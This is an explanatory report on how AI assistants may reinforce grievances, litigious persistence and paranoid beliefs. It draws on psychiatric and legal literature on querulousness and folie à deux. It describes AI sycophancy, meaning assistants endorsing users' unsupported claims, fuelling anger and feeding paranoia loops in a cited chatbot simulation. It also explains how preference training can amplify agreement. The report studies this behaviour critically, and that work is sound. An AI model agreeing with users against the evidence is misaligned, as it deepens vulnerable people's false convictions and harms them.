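# How AI assistants can reinforce grievances and litigious or paranoid conviction

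## The basic terms: grievance, delusion, vexatious litigation and sycophancy

People bring AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude their quarrels with employers, landlords, former partners and public offices. Usually little comes of this, but a small number of people keep pursuing a complaint despite every ruling against them, or become certain that others are plotting to harm them. An assistant that has only their account may agree with it and then write their next letter. The human side of the problem is old. *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners* (Mullen and Lester, 2006) traces laws against persistent litigants back to Prussia in 1793. Psychiatry, law and machine learning each have their own terms for parts of the problem, and confusing those terms can do real harm to the person they describe.

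In an invented example, an employee at an insurance company complains about her manager's overtime rules. Six weeks later, she does not get a promotion she expected. She asks an assistant whether the manager is retaliating. The next day she returns with an email that the manager signed more coldly than usual, and the day after that she describes a meeting that went ahead without her. She keeps coming back, each time with something she calls evidence. These details don't yet establish what is going on with her.

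### Grievance, overvalued idea, delusion

At the least, the employee has a grievance, a belief that someone has wronged her and owes her a remedy. Employers do punish people who complain, and her grievance may be justified, partly justified or unfounded. In *The querulant litigant*, an article written for judges, Lester distinguishes ordinary complainants by their sense of proportion. Their effort matches their loss, and they can negotiate and accept a reasonable settlement. They may still be angry. Mullen and Lester describe difficult complainants who feel victimised and trust only their own version of events, yet who will in the end "settle for the best deal they can extract". If the employee sends three furious emails to the personnel department and then takes a transfer with a raise, she was only a difficult complainant.

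Suppose instead that six months later she thinks about little else. A psychiatrist might now say she has an overvalued idea, an understandable belief that comes to dominate a person's life without being clearly delusional. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concept from its origin in the 1890s and contrasts it with delusion. A person with an overvalued idea has strong but not absolute conviction, keeps some insight, and defends the belief hard, though it is not completely fixed. The paper also warns against measuring conviction alone, because how far the belief controls the person's behaviour matters more. *Soaring seas, forest fires and deadly drought*, a paper on climate conspiracy theories, points out that an overvalued idea can even rest on true evidence. So the employee could be right about her manager and still have an overvalued idea about him. *Overvalued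 Ideas* concedes that clinicians have never used the term consistently, and it draws mostly on eating disorders, body image and obsessive–compulsive disorder, so its account applies to grievance only indirectly.

A persecutory delusion is a fixed false belief that others are harming the person or intend to. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* uses a two-part test from the psychologists Freeman and Garety: the person believes, without foundation, that harm is happening or about to happen, and that the persecutor intends it. The employee would meet this test if she became certain that the manager was reading her phone and that colleagues coughed to signal to one another. *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions* places such beliefs at the far end of a spectrum of mistrust that runs through the whole population, in which many people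 have a few paranoid thoughts but only a small number have many.

The definitions are hardest to apply in the cases where an assistant would need them. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* quotes DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, which calls a belief delusional when the person holds it against obvious proof to the contrary. That criterion works tolerably for the phone and the coughing but badly for the original suspicion, because a manager's private reason for choosing someone else can seldom be proved or disproved. A manager who really was retaliating would also meet both parts of the Freeman and Garety test, harm and intent. The delusion differs from accurate testimony only in what the belief is based on, and an assistant with one side of the story has little means of checking that.

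### Querulous behaviour, and being right

The term "querulous behaviour" describes conduct, namely pursuing a grievance far out of proportion to the original loss and seriously harming oneself and others in the process. The employee's behaviour would be querulous if she turned down a fair settlement, spent her savings on claims, and went on to demand the dismissal of the manager, then of the personnel officer who handled her complaint, then of the judge. Mullen and Lester attribute much of the difference between querulous people and other complainants to what they want. Most complainants want reparation or compensation, but querulous people also want retribution and public vindication, which complaints offices have no power to give. The same conduct may stem from an overvalued idea, a delusion or, in some cases, neither. Querulous paranoia is the older psychiatric name for cases in which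 the conviction of having been wronged is delusional.

A person can be both wronged and querulous, and apparently most querulous people have been wronged. Mullen and Lester write that the underlying grievance is "almost always based on some actual injustice", and Lester likewise writes that a genuine grievance usually sets off the complaining. So an assistant that confirms the employee was wronged has not told her whether her third lawsuit makes sense.

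The label can also be wrong. In Finland in 1977, a television salesman reported his employer and a large manufacturer for tax evasion and black-market sales. The authorities did not believe him, and when he tried to publicise the story, doctors diagnosed him with querulous paranoia and detained him for compulsory treatment. His allegations later proved true. Mullen and Lester, who retell the case, add that accused organisations commonly attribute a whistle-blower's motives to resentment over a lost job or a failed promotion, as the insurance company would with our employee.

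The Mental Health Legal Centre, in evidence to the Parliament of Victoria (2008), challenged the revival of querulous paranoia as a category and called the newer talk of unusually persistent complaints a contemporary way of describing annoying people. *Threat management*, a Swiss paper on preventing violence, argues more mildly that a sense of injustice and persistence are not enough to put someone in the category, since the person may be a critical citizen using a right. Mullen and Lester also see a risk of missing delusions. Some of their colleagues had classed as mere eccentricity a patient's conviction that governments would fall once the truth about the patient's dental treatment came out. However, Mullen and Lester's examples come from a narrow group. Courts had sent them most of their clinic patients after threats or violence, and all of those patients were men.

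### A court's label

"Vexatious litigant" is a legal status and implies no illness. In England and Wales, the government's public list, *Vexatious litigants*, uses the term for people who persistently bring cases without merit and whom the High Court has therefore barred from starting civil cases without permission. The test in section 42 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 is whether someone has brought vexatious proceedings "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground".

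The High Court of Justice's *HM Attorney General v Paul Richards* (2025) shows that the legal test for vexatious litigation depends little on the litigant's psychology. The judges counted 24 claims that one government lawyer had identified, 57 more that had started at a central money claims office, and about 20 new ones since 2023. Most concerned mobile phones that had supposedly never arrived or had not been repaired. Defending such a claim costs more than the sum at stake, and the judges inferred that the claimant might hope for a payment he was not due. They made no psychiatric finding about him. This pattern looks closer to opportunism than to a consuming sense of injustice, but the legal label covers both. Under the order, he can still bring a claim that has a proper basis if the High Court gives permission.

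California's test is more mechanical. According to the San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants* page, a person can be declared vexatious if, within seven years and without a lawyer, they brought at least five cases outside small claims court that they lost or that sat for two years without a hearing through their own fault. Other grounds include trying to reargue a decided case and repeatedly filing papers without merit. The first ground doesn't require bad faith, so five sincere but weak lawsuits could be enough. People who bring or defend a case without a lawyer are called self-represented litigants or, in American courts, pro se litigants.

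Lester and Mullen told the Parliament of Victoria (2008) that being a vexatious litigant does not in itself make someone a matter for psychiatry, though some vexatious litigants are. The employee in our example could be declared a vexatious litigant on the basis of her filings alone, even if her manager had retaliated.

### How an assistant learns to agree

The assistant in the example is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it on examples of instructions with good replies. Next comes preference training, which uses people's choices between pairs of replies to make the model more likely to produce the kind people like.

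That last stage often runs through a preference model, a second model that developers train to predict which replies people prefer. It gives each reply a score, r, and a common version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, ties the scores to people's choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An assistant could answer the employee's first question in two ways. Reply A tells her that this looks like retaliation. Reply B asks who got the post and what reasons the company gave. If raters pick A 73% of the time, A's score will be one point higher than B's. Training then multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores, and rescales the chances so that they add up to one. In a hypothetical case, the assistant gave agreeing replies 40% of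 the time before this stage, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every other reply. The share of agreeing replies would rise to about 64% at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 2. If the assistant had started at 1%, the share would reach only about 3% at β = 1.

If raters reliably favoured the reply that asks questions, the same procedure would make agreement rarer. But a rater reading these two replies does not know whether the manager retaliated, and may well choose the warmer one. Researchers disagree about how much this stage contributes in practice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) finds that common preference-training methods can produce sycophantic agreement as a side effect, while Yang and colleagues find that most of it is already present before this stage.

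Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts do not warrant it. Agreeing with a well-founded claim is good service, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) grades the user's claim before the reply, labelling it valid, refuted, contested or unsupported. On the first day the employee's claim is unsupported. An assistant that declares it true is being sycophantic even if she later proves right, because nothing she had told it justified that certainty. Sycophancy also doesn't have to sound like flattery. OpenAI's description of the sycophancy in a faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 included validating doubts and fuelling anger, which are closer to what could go wrong for someone with a grievance.

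### Validation and endorsement

An assistant can respond to the employee's distress without taking a position on her manager. Validation acknowledges a feeling, such as the pain of losing a promotion she had worked for, made worse by the silence afterwards. Endorsement confirms the belief or plan that comes with the feeling, such as that the manager is punishing her or that she should write to the board tonight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, notes that a model can be polite without accepting a false premise, and that a test that scores surface agreement may confuse politeness with acceptance.

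Researchers do not use "validation" and "endorsement" consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use "validation" for replies that affirm the user's claim, which this report calls endorsement. The ELEPHANT benchmark, one of the tests Yang and colleagues run, measures emotional validation separately from whether the reply accepts the user's premise. The second measure includes implicit endorsement, which is easy to miss. If the employee asks how to document her manager's retaliation and the assistant gives her a checklist, it has endorsed her belief without saying that it agrees.

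### What the assistant has to go on

Replies depend on deployment as well as training. Deployment means everything around the trained model: its instructions, what it retains about the user, how long chats may run, which version a subscriber pays for, and the company's usage rules and monitoring.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company, or a business building on its model, places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic's guide to its coding tool describes the system prompt as always loaded first and never visible to the user. A system prompt might tell an assistant to be supportive, or to ask for the other side of a dispute. The context window is all the text that the model can draw on when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the material the model learned from in training. Anthropic's *Understanding the context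 window* explains that messages and replies accumulate there as a chat goes on. If the employee keeps to one long chat, by the third week the window holds three weeks of her account and every earlier reply that agreed with it, but nothing from the manager except what she chose to paste in.

Stored memory carries material from one chat to another. As Anthropic describes it, the model writes a note in one conversation and the software adds it at the start of the next. When a single chat grows too long for the context window, a summary can replace it. The wording of such notes could matter a good deal. If the model writes that the user is dealing with a retaliating manager, rather than that she believes her manager is retaliating, the next conversation starts with her belief recorded as fact.

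### Adding conviction or typing it up

An assistant might add conviction that would not otherwise be there, or it might only record it. Suppose that after three months the employee is certain. The assistant may have made her more certain by agreeing with her on days when a friend would have changed the subject. Or she might have become just as certain with a notebook, and the assistant only typed up what she already believed. It could also have made the fourth lawsuit easier to write without changing her conviction.

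An induced delusion is one that a person adopts from someone close to them, or maintains with that person's support. Whether a chatbot can play that role is an open question. In a delusional spiral, a person grows more confident in a false belief over a series of exchanges with a chatbot. The term does not imply any particular cause.

Mullen and Lester considered an older form of the question, whether courts and complaints offices make people querulous or receive people who were already prone to it. In *Bleak House*, Dickens blamed the courts. When Mullen, Lester and their colleagues compared 52 unusually persistent complainants with a matched group of ordinary ones, they found no difference in how officials had first handled the complaints, and the persistent group's earliest letters often already had features typical of querulous writing. Mullen and Lester concluded that querulous people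 ranged from those with little prior vulnerability who had been severely provoked to those who would react this way to almost any slight. An assistant might make a great difference to the first kind of person and hardly any to the second. The employee's chat log could look much the same in either case, so distinguishing them would require knowing what happens to people with similar grievances who talk to an assistant that does not agree with them, or to no assistant.

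## How a complaint turns into querulous conviction

In 1857 the German forensic physician Johann Ludwig Casper described a disorder he named *Querulantenwahn*, the claimant's delusion. As *From Querulous to Suicidal* (Lévy, Prudent and colleagues, 2017) summarises it, the claimant first sues one person he regards as an enemy, then sues more and more people, rejecting each ruling as unfair and each judge as biased. According to *I'll See You in Court…Again* (Coffey, Brodsky and Sams, 2017), Casper thought that everyone resents a threat to their rights and will go to court if they must, but that people whom the courts disappoint can become fixated on getting justice, and that the fixation worsens until it is a full delusion.

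### A diagnosis that came and went

Psychiatrists after Casper disagreed about whether querulousness started in the person or in what had happened to him. Richard von Krafft-Ebing classed it as a kind of persecutory delusion. Emil Kraepelin, whose textbook shaped modern psychiatric classification, grouped it with paranoia in earlier editions but separated the two in the eighth, of 1909. By then he thought that these litigants were reacting to real legal injustices, whereas paranoia concerned imagined events and came from the patient's constitution. From the 1930s German psychiatrists reclassified querulousness as "psychopathic personality", which then meant a lasting abnormality of character. English lawmakers paid little attention to this debate. Parliament passed the first British statute against vexatious litigants in 1896, after Alexander Chaffers had brought 48 lawsuits against people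 including the Prince of Wales and the Speaker of the House of Commons.

In the later twentieth century the diagnosis nearly disappeared. The Australian forensic psychiatrists Mullen and Lester cite a Swiss count in which its use fell threefold over 80 years. They attribute the decline partly to a general distrust of the concept of paranoia and partly to dislike of labels such as "querulous psychopath". They found the timing odd, because ombudsmen and complaints departments were leading far more people to complain formally at the time.

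Mullen and Lester's 2006 article revived the subject as "querulous behaviour". They locate the pathology primarily in what people do and the harm it does them, and only secondarily in any abnormal state of mind behind it. Mullen gave a practical reason for this to the Victorian Parliament's Law Reform Committee, in its *Inquiry into vexatious litigants* (2008). He said that clinicians find it almost impossible to decide whether a complainant's belief is a delusion, while the damage is plain to see. The textbook chapter *Stalking and querulous behaviour* similarly treats both as problem behaviours.

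The diagnostic manuals still describe querulous conviction in terms of delusion. DSM-5 has no separate entry for it, but notes that a person with persecutory delusions may repeatedly seek satisfaction through the courts or the legislature. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's manual until ICD-11 began to replace it in 2022, lists paranoia querulans among the persistent delusional disorders. Neither description fits someone who ruins himself over a claim without being deluded.

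Researchers disagree about how to classify paranoia querulans. *Vexatious litigant vs paranoia querulans* (Pinzón-Espinosa, González-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 56 studies, selected from 1,381 distinct records in three databases. Of these, 26 tried to classify the condition. Nine classified it as a psychosis, five as a neurosis, five as a behavioural disorder, and seven as no psychiatric condition at all. Only one of the 56 studies dealt mainly with how to manage it. These counts can't show which classification is right, but they do show that a confident diagnosis would have little support.

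### From a loss to a cause

There is more agreement about the course. Mullen and Lester's fullest example is a small-business owner in his late forties who complained to his bank manager about errors in his mortgage documents. The errors were real but minor, and had probably worked in his favour. He was also short of money, and his marriage was in difficulty.

Lester thinks such timing is typical. He told the committee that a querulous person is most often a middle-aged man, obsessional and distrustful, who has always expected to achieve something later in life and now sees that he may not have much time left. The triggering loss tends to come on top of a divorce, trouble at work or an injury. A wrong that another man would dismiss can then come to represent all the disappointments of his life.

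After the bank rejected his complaint, the businessman took it to the banking ombudsman, stopped paying his mortgage and sued. A year later, he still had no outcome he could accept, so he went to the human rights commissioner, the securities commissioner and a consumer organisation, and filed more lawsuits. He first blamed the bank's accountant, and soon the manager and senior management as well. Later he also blamed the ombudsman, lawyers, judges, his wife and the police, and eventually the prime minister and the secret services.

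Mullen and Lester describe a set of beliefs that would produce this kind of growth. The person believes that anyone who does not fully support the cause is an enemy, that any delay means somebody is interfering, and that compromise is humiliation. He also believes that the outcome he wants must be possible because he is in the right. He therefore sees whoever rejects his claim as another wrongdoer, and can't take the rejection as evidence against it.

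Meanwhile, the complainant's aim shifts from compensation to vindication and punishment. According to Lester, a mediator can give querulous people everything they asked for, and a day later they will return with another demand. He believes that they want proof of their worth. The businessman came to expect millions in punitive damages and the collapse of the multinational that owned his bank. He also thought the public would recognise him as one of the great social reformers of his generation.

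By this point the losses have become a reason to go on. Foreclosure on the businessman's home loan set off another round of complaints. His business failed because he gave all his attention to the grievance. His marriage broke down, he drove away his few friends, and he ended up bankrupt and alone. Mullen and Lester compare such people to gamblers who could only be saved by a very big win. About four years after the first complaint, he made bomb threats against courts and banks, and the resulting prosecution brought him to Mullen and Lester's clinic.

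About a third of Mullen and Lester's patients believe that a conspiracy is spying on them. Mullen and Lester think such delusions can develop late, in people who were not psychotic when they first complained. If so, years of defeat and isolation help to produce the delusion, much as Casper supposed.

This account draws mainly on cases that ended badly, because the clinic mostly sees people who have already committed an offence. We therefore can't infer from it what share of people with a rejected claim go on to the later steps. Lester says that even among difficult complainants, the vast majority settle. Not every vexatious litigant follows this path, either. Lester described to the committee a study by the legal scholar Steve Hedley that covered about 16 years of vexatious litigants in England and Wales. In about half of them, the grievance spread from one target to the next. Nearly half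 seemed simply to enjoy suing people and did not wreck their lives by it, and about 5% repeatedly refiled the same case. After hearing all this, the committee's chair asked whether it was poetry or science. Mullen answered that he and Lester had run a comparison with a control group.

### Persistent and ordinary complainants compared

*Unusually persistent complainants* (Lester, Wilson and colleagues, 2004) studied persistent grievance directly by comparing persistent complainants with matched controls, though long before anyone could take a complaint to a chatbot. Experienced staff at six Australian ombudsman offices picked closed cases in which the complainant had been unusually persistent. The control for each case was the next person on their register of the same sex and similar age with a broadly similar complaint. Staff filled in the same questionnaire for both, and 96 of 110 questionnaires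 came back usable, covering 52 persistent complainants and 44 controls.

| | Persistent | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time involved with complaints organisations | 35 months | 8.3 months |
| Case resolved when closed | 23% | 87% |
| Sent more than ten letters | 60% | 9% |
| Changed the nature or grounds of the complaint | 31% | 0% |
| Sought compensation | 61% | 58% |
| Sought retribution, usually dismissal or prosecution | 43% | 11% |
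| Sought public recognition of their struggle | 25% | 0% |
| Damaged close relationships through the claim | 31% | 2% |
| Seriously harmed their own finances through it | 29% | 7% |
| Threatened staff by telephone or in person | 52% | 0% |

The two groups were about equally interested in money, and the difference in their other aims fits the shift that Mullen and Lester describe in their patients. Staff thought that most of the persistent group had suffered a substantial loss, but that 31% had not, compared with 9% of the controls. The finding that officials first handled both groups' complaints similarly also rests on staff judgements. Staff thought the handling was reasonable in 53% of the persistent group's cases and 46% of the controls'. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it had no information on how the complainants experienced those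 first contacts.

Some of the contrasts are partly circular, because staff chose the persistent group for being persistent, and such people would be expected to stay longer and write more. The findings on aims and threats are more informative, but they come from the same officials, who knew which group each person belonged to and were frightened of some of them. In a reply to the study, *In defence of complainants*, the psychiatrist Pal (2004) objects that the complaints had no independent legal review, so readers don't know their merits. The staff's estimates of loss only partly answer this objection, because the staff work for complaints offices.

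### What used to slow people down

Most people give up on a complaint early, when pursuing it would take more effort than it is worth. Lester illustrated this for the committee with a water bill that is $20 too high. To get the money back, he would have to find 30 years of bills, fill in a 30-page form and wait three months, so he would drop it. In another version, the clerk on the telephone insults him, and he resolves to have her sacked and to get a public apology from the head of the water board. The $20 then no longer limits what he will put into the complaint.

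Lawyers also restrained complainants, since they charge fees and can refuse a client. Mullen and Lester observe that litigants often represent themselves because they have run out of money or exhausted their lawyers' patience. Others dismiss the lawyer themselves. Lester, speaking as such a client, complained of counsel who "never quite says what I want them to say". Family and friends could be a restraint too. Mullen and Lester think that people drift into extreme beliefs partly because they lack, or ignore, the common sense of others. Those who become querulous tend to be isolated, or to think themselves too clever to need anyone's opinion.

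Legal costs and tired friends probably restrain a complainant best early on. Lester warned the committee that financial penalties do not stop a querulous litigant and only give him something new to litigate. Direct contradiction also tends to fail by then, producing suspicion or a long self-justification. Cost and friends are more likely to hold back the difficult majority, who settle, in Lester's account, because they still have something in their lives that they are unwilling to give up. All of this rests on clinical experience, and Lester and colleagues report no figures on how legal fees or friends' advice affected the course of a complaint.

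People can also encourage a complainant without meaning to. Ministers and royal households usually answer persistent petitioners with a bland letter expressing interest and goodwill. Mullen and Lester write that recipients treasure these letters and produce them as the ultimate proof that their cause is just.

The internet had made querulous complaints easier to pursue before AI assistants existed. Mullen told the committee in 2008 that self-declared vexatious litigants were running online support groups and giving each other legal advice that was "not bad". Judges had told Lester that querulous litigants' arguments were taking on a North American structure, which he attributed to websites. An assistant that can draft a 30-page document in a minute reduces the effort further.

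### Suicide and violence

Lester also told the committee that older research had found that 25% of such people had killed themselves. He and Mullen heavily qualified this figure, noting that the people in that research had made threats and that a judge at the time could send a litigant who irritated him to the local psychiatric hospital. Nobody seems to have produced a better number. Mullen had no doubt that some querulous people kill themselves, and the suicides he knew of were among people whom complaints organisations had blocked. In the ombudsman study, 16% of the persistent group and none of the controls threatened suicide if the office did not settle their complaint to their satisfaction.

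Lévy and colleagues interviewed 18 people in France who were engaged in long-term litigation. Four spoke of suicidal thoughts, and none had attempted suicide. Only one of the four, a man disputing the inheritance of his father's farm, struck the researchers as clearly querulous. He had gone on two hunger strikes and had thought of killing himself outside the office of his opponent's lawyer, but kept campaigning instead. This evidence is thin, but interviews with such litigants are rare. Coffey and colleagues, writing in the same year, believed that nobody had yet gathered empirical data directly from them.

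Lévy and colleagues also collected press reports of eight people, seven French and one Ivorian, who had set fire to themselves or tried to between 2008 and 2017, mostly at courts, town halls and other public buildings. Several had spent a long time pressing claims that officials had turned down. They argue that people despair when they lose their last hope of redress, and that choosing a public place makes the act an accusation. They interpret the cases through psychoanalytic theory, without psychiatric histories. Some of the eight hardly look querulous, such as the owner of a failing business and an unemployed man who had lost his benefits. The reports can't show how often querulous people attempt suicide.

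The paper advises officials to listen openly and to support the person's hope of compensation. Mullen and Lester would also listen, but would say at the outset what the system cannot deliver, and would close the case firmly once they had done what they could. Supporting a hope that no court will satisfy may only postpone the person's despair, while a blunt refusal may trigger it. No trial has compared the two approaches.

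The threats in the ombudsman study were usually calculated demands of the "if you do not, then" kind, and nobody who made them was prosecuted. Mullen told the committee that he and others had examined all fatal and near-fatal attacks on European politicians over 20 years. The largest group of attackers were people at the end of a long history of vexatious litigation, and they were responsible for most of the deaths. But such attacks are very rare and persistent complainants are not, so the risk from any one complainant could still be tiny. *Threat management* also warns that querulousness does not automatically come with a risk of violence.

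### Whether the diagnosis silences people

In Heinrich von Kleist's novella *Michael Kohlhaas* (1810), a nobleman keeps two horses belonging to Kohlhaas, a horse dealer, on the pretext of a permit that does not exist, and works them nearly to death. The nobleman's relatives at court have Kohlhaas's lawsuit thrown out, and Kohlhaas's wife dies of an injury she receives while trying to deliver a petition. Kohlhaas raises an armed band, burns down the nobleman's castle and sets fire to Wittenberg. A court finally grants his original claim in full, and the authorities behead him for his own crimes. Some clinicians have named the condition after him, which is awkward because his original complaint was justified. *Michael Kohlhaas Syndrome* (Ward, 2021) describes a patient whose Swiss discharge report gave that name as the diagnosis.

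Critics say that the label lets institutions treat a complaint against them as a symptom, and its history offers many examples. *Lunacy and Litigiousness* (1921), an article in the medical journal *The Hospital*, described a well-known form of insanity marked by constant appeals to authority. It argued that patients should have to persuade an official body that they had a case before they could sue the doctors who had certified them. The article assured readers that any reasonable complaint of ill-treatment "receives the attention it deserves". On that assumption, a patient who kept complaining only confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors applied much the same reasoning to the Finnish salesman they detained in 1977 for reporting a real tax fraud. Lester and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of criticism helped discredit the category.

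The clinicians reply that their definition does not depend on whether the complaint is true. Mullen and Lester exclude social reformers, who typically work with others, pursue limited aims and accept compromise. When in doubt, they would treat the person as a legitimate campaigner. They add that refusing to recognise a disorder also does harm, because people who might have had help lose their homes and families instead. Mullen also set the ethical condition that any special procedure for querulous complainants must benefit anyone whom staff place in it by mistake.

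This answer works better for the 1921 article than for Kohlhaas. Whoever calls a pursuit "out of proportion" has to decide what the original loss was worth, and is often the kind of official the person is complaining about. As Mullen and Lester themselves point out, whistle-blowers also gather new grievances and accuse more people over time, often because their employers really have begun to conspire against them. The Finnish salesman's behaviour alone would not reliably have cleared him, so somebody had to check the tax records.

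The case for the label also depends on being able to help the people who receive it. Lester and colleagues wrote that early identification would be "worse than useless" without an effective response, because it would stigmatise people. The evidence for such a response is still weak. Tewarie and van der Zwaard (2016), in *From querulous neurosis to querulous delusion*, found little support for either drugs or psychotherapy, and suggested combining early mediation by the courts with treatment to control emotions and limit harmful behaviour. Mullen and Lester report from their own clinic that low doses of antipsychotic drugs help, though often only after months. They avoid arguing with patients about who was right and talk instead about how the pursuit is harming them and their families. Patients who improved spent less of their lives on the grievance but still believed they had been right.

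## How one party's delusion takes hold in another

Querulous people tend to wear out potential allies, but a person with a delusion occasionally convinces someone close to them. The French physicians Lasègue and Falret described such cases in 1877 and called the condition *folie à deux*, madness shared by two. Under their criteria, which Arnone, Patel and Tan set out in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (2006), psychotic symptoms pass from a sick person to one or more healthy people, who then elaborate on the delusion. Lasègue and Falret associated the condition with women who lived more or less confined.

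Psychiatrists call the person who first develops the delusion the primary, and the person who adopts it the secondary. StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, gives the traditional picture of a rigid, dominant primary and a passive, suggestible, isolated secondary, who sometimes has a physical disability or limited intelligence.

In the early 1940s Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four types of shared psychosis. In imposed psychosis, a healthy person adopts the delusion and soon loses it once the pair are separated. In communicated psychosis, the second person resists for a long time, gives in, and then keeps the delusion even after separation. In the third type, two predisposed people develop the same delusion simultaneously. In the fourth, someone already psychotic picks up new delusions from another psychotic person. ICD-10 groups these types under "induced delusional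 disorder". The American manual, the DSM, called the condition shared paranoid disorder and later shared psychotic disorder, but DSM-5 no longer gives it a separate entry.

### Closeness and isolation

Arnone and colleagues analysed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. In all but one, the two people belonged to the same nuclear family, most often as a couple. Twenty-seven of the case reports mentioned social isolation. The secondary's exposure to the primary's psychosis averaged about six years in the reports that gave its length, but it varied enormously. Persecution was the most common theme, as it was in an earlier review of 61 cases from 1942 to 1993, in which 46 primaries had persecutory delusions and eight had grandiose ones. The older literature is therefore relevant to grievance, although believing in a persecutor is different from pursuing a claim against one.

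*Shared psychotic disorder* (Arulanandam, Cole and colleagues, 2023) describes a married couple in England. The wife, 62, had believed for about ten years that the neighbours on one side were talking about her through the wall. Her husband, 57 and quieter, began to hear the neighbours on the other side in about March 2020. He had skin cancer and had become housebound, and the pandemic isolated the couple further. They covered their windows and lived in one room. He called the police several times and posted recordings online as evidence, but the police spoke to the neighbours and found nothing.

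He eventually stopped eating and went to hospital, where staff asked his wife for her account, and she confirmed his. The clinicians concluded only later that she was the primary and had been ill for years without anyone noticing. StatPearls attributes much of the power of isolation to the lack of social comparison, since a frightened person has nobody else to check an impression with. This husband and wife could check with each other, but each confirmed what the other believed.

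### What happens on separation

Doctors traditionally treated the secondary by separating the pair, but nobody has a good figure for how often this is enough. In the cases that Arnone and colleagues collected, doctors used separation alone for eight of the 42 secondaries (19%) and combined it with medication for 13. These figures show which treatments doctors chose, not how many patients recovered.

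The reviews that do address recovery disagree about whether separating the pair helps. *Induced psychotic disorder* (Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman, 1993) reviewed case reports published since 1974 and found that separation gave better short-term results than leaving the pair together, particularly when the secondary was a child. The case reports seldom gave long-term results. Arulanandam and colleagues cite a later review with conflicting findings. It includes a paper on children and adolescents that found no relation between separation and remission, and another that found separation seemed sufficient for some secondaries. StatPearls adds that separation may make some patients worse.

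Individual cases are hard to interpret too. *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* reports on a woman who had carried a diagnosis of schizophrenia for ten years. Her records suggested that her symptoms cleared shortly after each separation from her twin, who remained psychotic. The English husband also improved in hospital, away from his wife, but by then he was taking an antipsychotic and an antidepressant. His voices came back when he went home on leave. He no longer heard them after his discharge, though he still believed the neighbours had targeted him in the past.

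Arnone and colleagues doubt that most secondaries are healthy people who adopt a delusion. Twelve of their 42 secondaries had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression. The researchers suggest that a susceptible person might have become psychotic anyway, and that living with the primary may only determine when this happens. The pairs are often blood relatives, so some probably also share a genetic vulnerability. The question remains open, partly because treated cases are rare. In *Folie à deux*, Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026) still find too little information on prognosis or on how often relatives who live with a deluded person adopt the delusion.

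### A paid helper

A case that Ward reported in 2021 as Michael Kohlhaas syndrome involves a helper from outside the family. A 50-year-old Swiss woman spent several weeks travelling around Britain, telling the police that her family was working with Swiss police, doctors and the mafia to kill her. She wanted legal help to have this investigated, and was in close contact with a woman in London who claimed she could provide legal aid for a fee. After the patient was admitted to a psychiatric ward, staff came to think that this legal aid was reinforcing her persecutory delusions.

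They then learned that she had already been in psychiatric detention in Switzerland, where doctors had also diagnosed *folie à deux*. Ward's published abstract does not identify the other person in that diagnosis. The order of events suggests that the London woman did not give the patient her delusion, but she may have sustained it by treating it as a legal matter. A person who believes the police want her dead has some reason to think she has a case if she is paying a helper to work on it.

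The helper also had a financial reason to keep any doubts to herself. It is unknown whether she believed the story, and it might have made little difference to the patient. This case is the closest match in the clinical literature on shared delusion to an assistant that drafts letters for a querulous person. The evidence is slight, because the abstract includes the staff's judgement but none of the correspondence, and no information on whether the patient improved after losing touch with her helper.

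### A technological folie à deux

Chatbots can offer the same kind of support to far more people. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot and its user can come to resemble two people with a shared delusion. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are excluding him. The chatbot tends to agree, partly because of its training and partly because it adapts to what is already in the conversation. To the user, the agreement looks like independent confirmation from someone knowledgeable and sympathetic, so he becomes surer. He then writes his next message with more certainty, and the chatbot's next reply draws on that message too.

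Dohnány and colleagues think that the same loop strengthens the user's attachment to the chatbot, which may leave him with less time for people who would disagree. They expect the greatest effect in people with psychosis, who often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and in people who are lonely or socially anxious. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

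To illustrate the loop, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user with some degree of paranoia, and another copy play the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user saying that his team had not invited him to lunch and that this felt intentional. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and a third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Each side's paranoia predicted paranoia in the other side's next message.

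Many workplace grievances begin with something like a missed lunch. But the simulation involved no people, and the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. Part of the result was therefore built into the set-up. The simulation shows that two language models can produce such a loop under those instructions, but it doesn't show that people become deluded this way. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is.

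### How far the comparison holds

By a strict definition, a chatbot and its user cannot have *folie à deux*. Arulanandam and colleagues cite older criteria that require the partners to have a close relationship, hold identical delusions, and accept each other's delusions. With a chatbot, the relationship could be close only on the user's side. Dohnány and colleagues accept this. When they refer to a chatbot's beliefs, they mean its ability to play the role of someone who has beliefs.

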